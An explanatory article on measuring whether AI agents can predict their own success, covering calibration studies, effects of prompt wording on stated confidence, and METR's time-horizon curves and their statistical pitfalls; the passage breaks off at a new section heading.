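Newer models are better calibrated, at least when they judge finished work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also trail today's leading models.

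The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative and has to change bookings or issue refunds correctly. Each agent tried every task five times. It rated its confidence after finishing, so the results are not directly comparable with predictions made in advance.

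Recent models were noticeably better calibrated on both benchmarks, especially the Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Whether agents appear to be getting better at recognizing their failures therefore depends on which benchmark is used.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately trained for calibration. But calibration can also improve because agents succeed more often. An agent that always states 95% confidence is overconfident by 45 points if it succeeds half the time and by only 10 points if it succeeds 85% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Higher success rates can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models' confidence stayed close to their success rates even as tasks got harder, and a fixed confidence would not have.

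The study's overall measure of predictability, one minus the Brier score, has the same weakness. An agent that always predicts its average success rate scores 0.76 if that rate is 60% and 0.91 if it is 90%.

GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, from simple lookups to tasks that combine many tools. Calibration and discrimination were modestly worse on the harder levels, although models varied considerably.

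### How wrong answer keys create overconfidence

The τ-bench results above cover only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that predictability was better on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set for almost every agent, and that calibration improved most.

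If an agent completes a task and assigns a high probability to its success, but is marked as failing because the answer key is wrong, it looks overconfident. Let s be the agent's true success rate and ε the share of its successes that the grader marks as failures. The recorded success rate is s(1 − ε), so the measured overconfidence gap grows by εs.

For example, suppose an agent states 90% on all 50 tasks and completes 90% of them. If the grader rejects half of its correct results on the 24 faulty tasks, its recorded success rate is 45% on those and 68.4% overall. This perfectly calibrated agent would look overconfident by almost 22 points. Graders can also be too lenient. If they pass a share φ of the agent's failures, the gap shrinks by φ(1 − s), and an overconfident agent can appear well calibrated.

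Grading errors also make an agent look worse at ranking, and the damage grows as the agent improves. Suppose the agent's true AUROC is 0.90 and the grader randomly marks 10% of its successes as failures:

| True success rate | Real failures per 100 tasks | Successes marked as failures | Recorded AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 20 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 95% | 5 | 9.5 | 0.64 |

At a 95% success rate, most recorded failures are really successes, and no predictor could distinguish them from the successes that were recorded correctly. An evaluator who sees AUROC fall as models improve should therefore check the answer key for errors before concluding that newer models are worse at predicting their own mistakes.

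Wrong answer keys may not explain all of the improvement on the 26 tasks. Ambiguous instructions can make an agent actually fail, and an agent that was confident of success on such a task was overconfident. Twenty-six tasks is also a small sample, even with five runs of each.

### Asking a model what it is good at

All the predictions so far concern single questions or tasks. A user with thousands of similar questions might instead ask the model beforehand how well it will do on the whole set. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tried this with 31 data tables on subjects such as flight delays, diabetes and bank marketing. The model had to predict one column from the others, for example whether a customer would open a deposit account.

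Researchers described each table to the model and asked it to rate its skill from 1 to 5 and from 0 to 1, and to predict its own AUROC. These ratings were unrelated to actual performance for three smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, but somewhat related for GPT-4o. All four models are much less capable than those in use today. Newer models may predict their performance better, since the ratings were better for the most capable of the four.

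Models did better on tables where their predictions varied widely from row to row. Even for GPT-4o, this spread was a more reliable sign of success than the model's estimate of its own performance, and neither measure requires knowing the correct answers. The spread explained about 60% of the variation in AUROC for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that gives nearly the same probability for every customer has probably not found anything useful in the data.

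Success on one column was also a poor guide to success on another column of the same table. Ren and colleagues found that 81% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUROC was between columns of the same table, and only 19% was between tables. Broad categories can therefore mislead. An evaluator who finds that a model predicts well on one medical question can't assume that it will predict well on the next, even with the same patients.

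Part of this variation arises because some columns are harder for anyone to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided GPT-4o mini's AUROC by that of a conventional statistical model trained on the correct answers, the share of variation between tables rose to 53%. GPT-4o mini was better at some subjects than others, but differences in column difficulty had largely hidden this.

The best question to ask may also depend on the task. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 tasks and then rate their confidence and six other things, including the effort the task took and their ability to do it. Low effort ratings were the best sign of success on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings worked better on recall tasks.

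On the standard tasks, using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average of 10.1 points for proprietary models and 8.4 points for open ones. These gains are probably too high, because whichever of the seven ratings does best on a given set of results does so partly by luck. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also grouped the tasks into eight domains, such as coding and science, and found no clear match between the domain and the best rating.

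### Training agents to predict failure

If models don't predict their own success well by default, developers can train them to do so, as Kadavath and colleagues did with trivia. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026) applies this kind of training to agents. The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At every step, the agent chose an action and estimated its chance c of completing the chore.

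The agent tried each chore six times. Each step then earned a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is one minus the Brier score, so on its own it rewards honest predictions. But each trained version also had an extra term to control how the predictions spread out. In one version the extra term was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at c = 0.5. If the true chance of success is p, the total reward is then highest at

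c = (p + 0.2)/1.4

An agent with a 5.7% chance of success, the average over all steps in ALFWorld, would get the most reward by stating about 18%. The reward is therefore no longer proper, which probably explains much of that version's remaining calibration error of 0.115. Two versions with a different extra term had errors of about 0.05.

Before training, the calibration error was 0.419, so all four versions look like a great success. A comparison with a constant prediction, equal to the average success rate, gives a more modest picture:

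| ALFWorld | Untrained | Four trained versions | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137 to 0.157 | 0.161 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 | 0.5 |
| AUROC between chores, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 | 0.5 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same chore, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 | 0.5 |

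Over all steps, the trained agents' Brier scores are at best slightly better than the constant's. Most of the improvement came from learning that success is rare, as Hathidara acknowledges. (About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, which implies that failed attempts ran about four times as long.)

The agents also got better at predicting which individual chores they would complete. At the first step, before they had received feedback on any action, AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agents still completed about as many chores as before.

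Training mainly helped the agents recognize earlier which chores they would fail. They did not clearly improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore.

The results were different in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. Training raised AUROC between attempts at the same game by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full game. The agent's success rate also rose from 15% to 26%.

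The agent trained again in TextWorld before it was tested there, so the result Hathidara describes as transfer to a second environment is a transfer of the training method. It remains untested whether an agent that has learned to predict its failures at household chores could also predict them in an adventure game without new training.

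## The same coding tasks judged before, during and after the attempt

Kadavath and colleagues asked for a prediction before each attempt, and Rabanser and colleagues asked after it. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing their results can't show how much the timing of the question matters. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, kept the attempts the same and varied only how they obtained the predictions.

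They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix or extend a real software project. The changes are large, averaging 107 lines across about four files. Three models attempted every task: GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all older than today's leading models. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success. It could read the project's files but could not edit them or run any code. It made its estimate in one of four settings:

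- before the attempt, from the task description and the project's files
- during the attempt, from a record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps
- after the attempt, from the finished patch (the proposed change to the code)
- after the attempt, from the same patch, but with instructions to look for bugs first

The second agent's estimate cannot affect the first agent's work, so each model has the same 100 results and the same capability setting regardless of how the prediction was obtained.

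| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted at 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Predicted at 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Predicted at 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

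(The figures for before the attempt and for bug-finding are the success rate plus the published overconfidence gap.)

Gemini's average prediction before the attempt was 99%, so its predictions could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks. Across all models and methods, 62% of predictions for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of predictions for successful tasks were below 30%.

A lower success rate makes the same predictions look more overconfident, so comparing settings for one model is safer than comparing models with each other.

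### Falling confidence during the attempt

All three models became less confident as the attempt went on. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and its confidence dropped in 97% of attempts. (In Barkan and colleagues' step-by-step test, by contrast, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident.)

A drop in confidence is useful only if it is larger in attempts that will fail. Claude's confidence fell by 38 points on average in failed attempts and by 46 points in successful ones, so the drop was slightly misleading. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. GPT's stayed close to chance, while Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

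These estimates would also be hard to reproduce in a live run, because nobody knows when an agent has taken 75% of its steps until it has finished.

Once the patch was complete, Claude's average estimate rose from 17% to 61%. During the attempt, the prompt contained the agent's work so far and a question about signs of confusion. Afterwards, it contained the finished patch and a question about whether the patch was correct. Because both the information and the wording changed, the experiment doesn't show which change caused the increase.

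Claude's estimates show how averaging over settings can hide errors. They were 31 points too high at 25% of the steps and 10 points too low at 75%. The average of the two is about 10 points too high, although the typical error is about 20 points. If an evaluator collected three late estimates for every early one, the average gap would almost vanish:

(31 − 10 − 10 − 10)/4 = 0.25 points

A correction learned from the early estimates would fail later, since subtracting 31 points from an estimate of 17% gives a negative probability.

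Reporting the ECE for each setting would not fully solve this, because the ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Claude was overconfident by 10 points halfway through the attempt and underconfident by 10 points at 75%, but its ECE was similar both times (0.19 and 0.21).

### Looking for bugs first

Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one task, a patch was supposed to make a book identifier appear in a library website's search results, but it failed. In an ordinary review, the second agent gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. When asked to look for bugs, it noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

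| Model and setting | ECE | Brier score | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, before | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| GPT, after | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| GPT, looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini, before | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemini, after | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Gemini, looking for bugs | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude, before | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
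| Claude, after | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Claude, looking for bugs | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Even the best of these Brier scores is worse than the score from always predicting the model's own success rate, which would be 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude.

The ECE can improve in two ways. The bug-finding prompt might lower every prediction by about the same amount, which helps any overconfident predictor but adds no information. Or it might lower predictions more for bad patches than for good ones, which would help a user tell them apart. Kaddour and colleagues checked this by comparing the average drop for successes and failures:

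| | Drop for successes | Drop for failures | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt produced a nearly uniform shift. For Gemini and Claude, it seems to have added information, but chance could explain the difference between the drops (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

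A prompt can lower predictions more for failures than for successes without adding information. Suppose a reviewer gives every good patch 95% and every bad one 85%, and a new prompt changes these to 90% and 60%. Predictions drop 5 points for good patches and 25 for bad ones, but the reviewer could already tell them apart perfectly, and a simple formula could have made the same change. An evaluator should therefore also check whether AUROC has risen, because a formula that keeps the predictions in the same order cannot raise it.

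### Platt scaling

Platt scaling is one such formula. It turns an original score s into a probability q:

q = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

The evaluator chooses a and b to fit past results. If s is the logarithm of the predicted odds, a stretches or compresses the predictions, much as a temperature does, and b moves them all up or down. For example, with a = 1 and b = −1.6, a prediction of 73% becomes 35%, and 95% becomes 79%. The predictions stay in the same order as long as a is positive.

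Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Kaddour and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the scaling formula on the same 100 tasks they used to test it. The 0.01 suggests some overlap, because even a perfectly calibrated predictor that gave every task 35% would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on a new sample of 100 tasks.

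The result still supports the paper's conclusion that bug-finding gave GPT no benefit that recalibration could not provide. But it does not show that GPT's recalibrated predictions were useful, since a constant prediction of 35% would have an ECE of zero on these tasks. Unlike the bug-finding prompt, Platt scaling also requires past results from similar tasks.

AUROC alone would not show most of the benefit of recalibration. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* applies Platt scaling to agents' stated confidence on Tau2-Bench. This changed AUROC by about 0.3 standard errors, but changed a proper score of the confidence stated throughout each run by about 43 standard errors.

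### What 100 tasks cannot show

For all three models, predictions made before the attempt had a higher AUROC than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, which is the study's most surprising result. Kaddour and colleagues state this result without qualification in the abstract on the conference website, but in the full paper they say only that earlier predictions tend to be better.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The estimated chance of success before the attempt was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a neat patch, the reviewer gave it an 82% chance, but it failed.

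The evidence for a general effect of timing is weak. AUROC differed by 0.04 for GPT, 0.02 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude. For GPT and Claude, the before and after intervals overlap by more than half their width, and Kaddour and colleagues give no intervals for Gemini in these two settings. If timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all differ in the same direction a quarter of the time. These three are not fully independent, because the models attempted the same tasks.

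Only one of the seven published intervals in the table lies entirely above 0.5, so most of these predictions may rank tasks no better than guessing would. Halving the width of the intervals would take about 400 tasks.

The sample is large enough to establish overconfidence after an ordinary review, because predicted success rates exceed actual ones by 34 to 55 points and the standard error of each actual rate is at most five points. But the sample is too small to show whether overconfidence differs between kinds of coding task. Gemini succeeded only 22 times, so dividing its results into five categories would leave four or five successes in each.

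### The same answer with different confidence

Researchers have studied the effects of wording in more detail with short questions, which take much less compute to run than coding tasks. They can measure confidence in two main ways. Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how confident it is. Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer.

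Confidence measured from token probabilities can look clearly better than the confidence a model states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. It also reports that a measure based on token probabilities separates their right and wrong answers much better.

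But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the result of such a comparison can depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models on each of four sets of questions. They kept each answer's wording, stated confidence and grade fixed, and measured its token confidence first after the bare question and then after the original prompt, which had asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct.

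| Token confidence in the same answers | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| Direction of error | Too low in 18 of 20 combinations | Too high in all 20 |
| Average ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| Average AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 |

The average ECE hardly changed, even though the models went from strongly underconfident to strongly overconfident. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, which was higher than that of token confidence after the bare question but lower than that of token confidence after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, switching between these two prompts changed which signal had the higher AUROC, by more than statistical error could explain.

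Most of the improvement in ranking came from telling the model to give a short answer, and very little from asking it for a probability. One likely reason is that a model given only a question tends to begin with a full sentence, so even a correct short answer gets a low token probability.

Recalibration did not carry over between the two prompts. In all 20 combinations, Platt scaling fitted on one prompt and applied to scores from the other gave a worse Brier score than Platt scaling fitted on the prompt that produced the scores. The Brier score was worse by an average of 0.128 when the scaling was fitted on the original prompt and 0.049 when it was fitted on the bare question.

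The grading rule also affected the results. In 15 of the combinations, requiring an exact match with a reference answer reduced average accuracy from 49% to 39%. This stricter rule changed the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence after the bare question by 0.181 on average. Changing the ECE calculation had a much smaller effect, of at most 0.027.

### Whose answer it is and how the question is worded

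Models also tend to be more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) placed the same answer in either the model's previous reply or the user's message. It did this for every option in a set of multiple-choice questions, including options the model would not have chosen.

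Across six open models, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on the measure, when the answer was presented as the model's own. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points higher. The effect varied widely across models. When asked for a percentage, one Qwen3 model gave 35 points more to answers presented as its own, while the largest Llama model gave less than 2 points more. The wording of the percentage question also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for part of the difference.

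Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence. This would probably not have solved the overconfidence in the coding study, where the second agent was already reviewing another agent's patch and its estimates were still 34 to 55 points too high.

Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks, and both rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's higher ratings may reflect better work rather than a bias towards its own patches, since it completed more of the 100 tasks.

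Even small changes to the confidence question can change a model's stated confidence. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tried seven versions of it. Some asked for a "probability" and others for "confidence" or "certainty". The scales also differed, and two versions used phrases such as "Highly Likely", which the researchers converted to numbers. On average, a model's stated confidence in an answer had a standard deviation of 0.087 across the seven versions. When the researchers reworded the instruction to answer the question instead, and the answer kept the same meaning, the standard deviation was only 0.014.

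That average is small, but some individual cases are extreme. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers to a question about titanium under ten versions of the answering instruction. It then stated a confidence of 1 for five of the answers and 0 for the other five.

Newer models' probability estimates also depend on how the question is asked. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on everyday inferences. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the extremes of the scale by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. The questions were not about the models' own success and had no correct probability, so the study cannot show which format is better calibrated.

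### What must stay the same in a comparison

To compare the calibration of two prediction settings, an evaluator needs to keep the following the same, apart from whatever the comparison is meant to test:

- the model, the attempts and the grading rule
- the information available to the predictor, including how much of the attempt it sees
- the wording of the question, the response scale and whose work the prompt says it is
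- the signal, and for token confidence the full text before the answer
- any recalibration and the data used to fit it
- the calibration measure and its bins

The predictor's effort also belongs on this list. In the coding study, ordinary reviews took 12.7 steps and cost $0.23 per task on average, while bug-finding reviews took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52. The lower ECE of the bug-finding reviews may therefore come partly from their length rather than from the instruction to look for bugs. Giving ordinary reviewers the same number of steps would help separate the two effects.

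## Success probabilities fitted to past results: METR's curve and trained predictors

An evaluator can also predict success without asking the model how confident it is. A statistical model fitted to past results on many tasks can estimate how success depends on some feature of each task, such as how long it takes a person. These predictions don't depend on how a confidence question is worded. The main risk is that new tasks differ from the old ones in ways the feature doesn't capture.

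### METR's success curve

METR's time horizons come from a predictor with a single feature, the time a skilled person needs for the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can grade the results. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

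METR then fits a logistic curve for each AI model. If a task takes a person time t, the predicted probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model has an even chance. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is simpler when written as odds:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.8. A 2-hour task is a quarter of the horizon, so the odds of success are 4^0.8, or about 3 to 1, and the probability is 75%. Each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds by 43%. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

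80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

For this model, it is about 85 minutes.

According to a March 2026 note, METR has the model attempt each task several times and chooses the values of h and β that give the best logarithmic score on the results. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, with between 1 and 20 tasks in each. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a family of one. It would count 16 times as much if all tasks had equal weight, and the same amount if all families had equal weight.

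The 80% horizon is calculated from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, not measured separately. METR pointed out in January 2026 that doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the curve. The formula also gives a horizon for any success rate, even one the data don't support. In the example, it gives a 99% horizon of 92 seconds. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with grading errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

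### Different horizons in different domains

A curve fitted to software tasks can be badly wrong in other domains. Suppose the model in the example has a horizon of 48 minutes in another domain, ten times shorter than in software. With the same slope, its odds of success on a 2-hour task are 0.4^0.8, or about 0.48 to 1, which is a 32% chance. The software curve gives 75%, which is 43 points too high.

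| Horizon compared with software | 50% horizon | Chance of success on a 2-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 8 hours | 75% |
| 10 times shorter | 48 minutes | 32% |
| 40 times shorter | 12 minutes | 14% |
| 100 times shorter | 5 minutes | 7% |

Fitting one curve to both domains would not solve the problem. If each domain supplied half of the 2-hour tasks, the best single prediction would be 54%, which is 21 points too high for one domain and 21 points too low for the other.

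METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found even larger differences across nine existing benchmarks, using results up to 2025. Time horizons for software, maths contests and science questions ranged from 50 minutes to more than 200. For visual computer use, in which the model operates ordinary programs and websites, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. One computer-use benchmark's developers had attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which have little to do with how long the task would take a person.

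All these horizons have since grown. METR found that the computer-use horizon was growing about as fast as the software horizon, so the ratio between them may not have changed much. The ratio is uncertain, though, because for some benchmarks METR had only overall scores. It could not estimate a slope from those, so it assumed the average slope from its software tasks (0.87 in the formula above).

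In some domains, task length hardly predicts success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The price of a freelance coding job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time a task takes humans only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of work tasks.

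Even within software, success can vary between tasks of the same length. METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

### Failures on very short tasks

The curve also fits very easy tasks poorly. It gives the model in the example a 99.8% chance of success on a task that takes a person ten seconds, but AI models occasionally fail such tasks. One such failure adds 6.4 to the logarithmic score, about nine times as much as a failure on an 8-hour task (0.69). Flattening the curve reduces this penalty but also changes the predictions for every other length.

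METR tested how much this matters by refitting the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 with every result on tasks under 15 minutes changed to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Actual results | Short tasks all counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% horizon | about 70 minutes | just over 2 hours |
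| Slope | about 0.6 | about 0.9 |
| Predicted success on a 2-hour task | 74% | 80% |
| Predicted success on a 24-hour task | 40% | 29% |

(The slopes and the last two rows follow from the two horizons.)

Only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop in its 50% horizon. METR says the likely reason is that this model was the closest to the limit of the suite, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours. With few long tasks to constrain the right-hand end of the curve, failures on short tasks could shift that end.

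METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. One multiplies every prediction by 0.995, to allow for occasional lapses on trivial tasks. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2.

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of this drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

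### Testing on unseen task families

METR compared the curves by fitting them with one task family left out at a time and scoring how well they predicted the results for that family. For example, it fitted GPT-5's curve without GPT-5's attempts at any of the hypothesis-testing tasks, then scored the curve's predictions of those attempts. It repeated this for every family and every model.

Leaving out single tasks would have been an easier test. Tasks in a family can be very similar, so a method could have scored well by fitting the quirks of a family it had already seen.

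A curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions by both squared error and the logarithmic score. METR suggests that the noise from estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit. Using a common slope also lowers the estimated 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 8.4 hours and raises its 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 96 minutes.

The common slope may have had a small advantage in this test. METR removed only one model's attempts at a task family, so other models' attempts at the same tasks could still influence the slope. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian ran a stricter test, dividing 79 families into five groups and removing each group for all 26 models at once. The common slope still beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures.

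The 12 measures combine four proper scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the scores are the Brier and logarithmic scores. The other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon costs 0.8, and a success on a longer task costs 0.2. If 80% of tasks of some length succeed, the expected cost is 0.16 whether the horizon is just above that length or just below it. At shorter lengths, where success is more likely, it is cheaper to put the task inside the horizon, and at longer lengths it is cheaper to leave it outside. The true 80% horizon therefore has the lowest expected cost. (Nguyen and Fithian average this score over nearby success rates to reduce noise.)

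Nguyen and Fithian then let the curve bend, and both of their versions had better average scores than the common slope on all 12 measures. The main reason is that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so the standard curve falls too steeply there. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The bend mostly improved predictions for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, all the curves were nearly the same.

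These tests measure how well a curve predicts new families of software tasks, but not how well it would predict computer use or video questions, because the suite has no such families to leave out.

### Typical tasks and randomly drawn tasks

A predicted 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length could mean that the model has an even chance on each task, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the other half. METR's results are in between. METR's curve gave GPT-5 a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

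This matters when deciding whether to retry after a failure. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, a first attempt at a random task has a 50% chance of success. After a failure, a second attempt at the same task has only a 17% chance, because most failures come from tasks the model never completes.

The spread in difficulty also makes "80% success" ambiguous, since it can refer to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to one drawn at random from all tasks of that length. Suppose the model in the first example has an 80% chance on a typical 85-minute task. It has a 39% chance on 85-minute tasks that are as hard for it as typical tasks ten times as long, and a 96% chance on those that are as easy as typical tasks a tenth as long. If the three kinds are equally common, its chance on a randomly drawn 85-minute task is 72%.

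The hard tasks lower the average by more than the easy ones raise it, because the chance of success on an easy task can't exceed 100%. The model's chance of success on a random task is 80% at a length of about 39 minutes, less than half the typical figure. At 50%, the two meanings agree in this example because the effects of the hard and easy tasks cancel.

Someone who will give a model whatever tasks come up needs the figure for randomly drawn tasks. METR's curve is closer to that figure, because METR fits it to all attempts at tasks of each length, both easy and hard. Nguyen and Fithian calculate the figure explicitly in one of their versions, a hierarchical model that estimates each task's difficulty and then averages over the spread of difficulties.

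### The longest tasks

The curve is least reliable for long tasks, where the strongest models' horizons fall. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person 8 hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the horizon of Opus 4.6. With a slope of 0.6, the model's chance of completing a 12-hour task could range from 38% to 74%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a notice on its results page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

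That notice was about the January suite. On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

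Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence of how likely a model is to succeed at choosing a research direction.

Adding longer tasks extends the range of the curve, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with length in the same way. The times for long tasks are also less certain, because METR more often has to estimate them. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. For the model in the example, a fourfold error in a task's time would change a 50% prediction to 75% or 25%.

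ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Random uncertainty widened the intervals by only 14%. But people also differ in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as those differences would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Predictions for METR's own tasks would not change, because the task times and the horizon would shift together. For a new task timed correctly, however, the prediction could be anywhere from 61% to 86% instead of 75%.

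### Predictors that use more features

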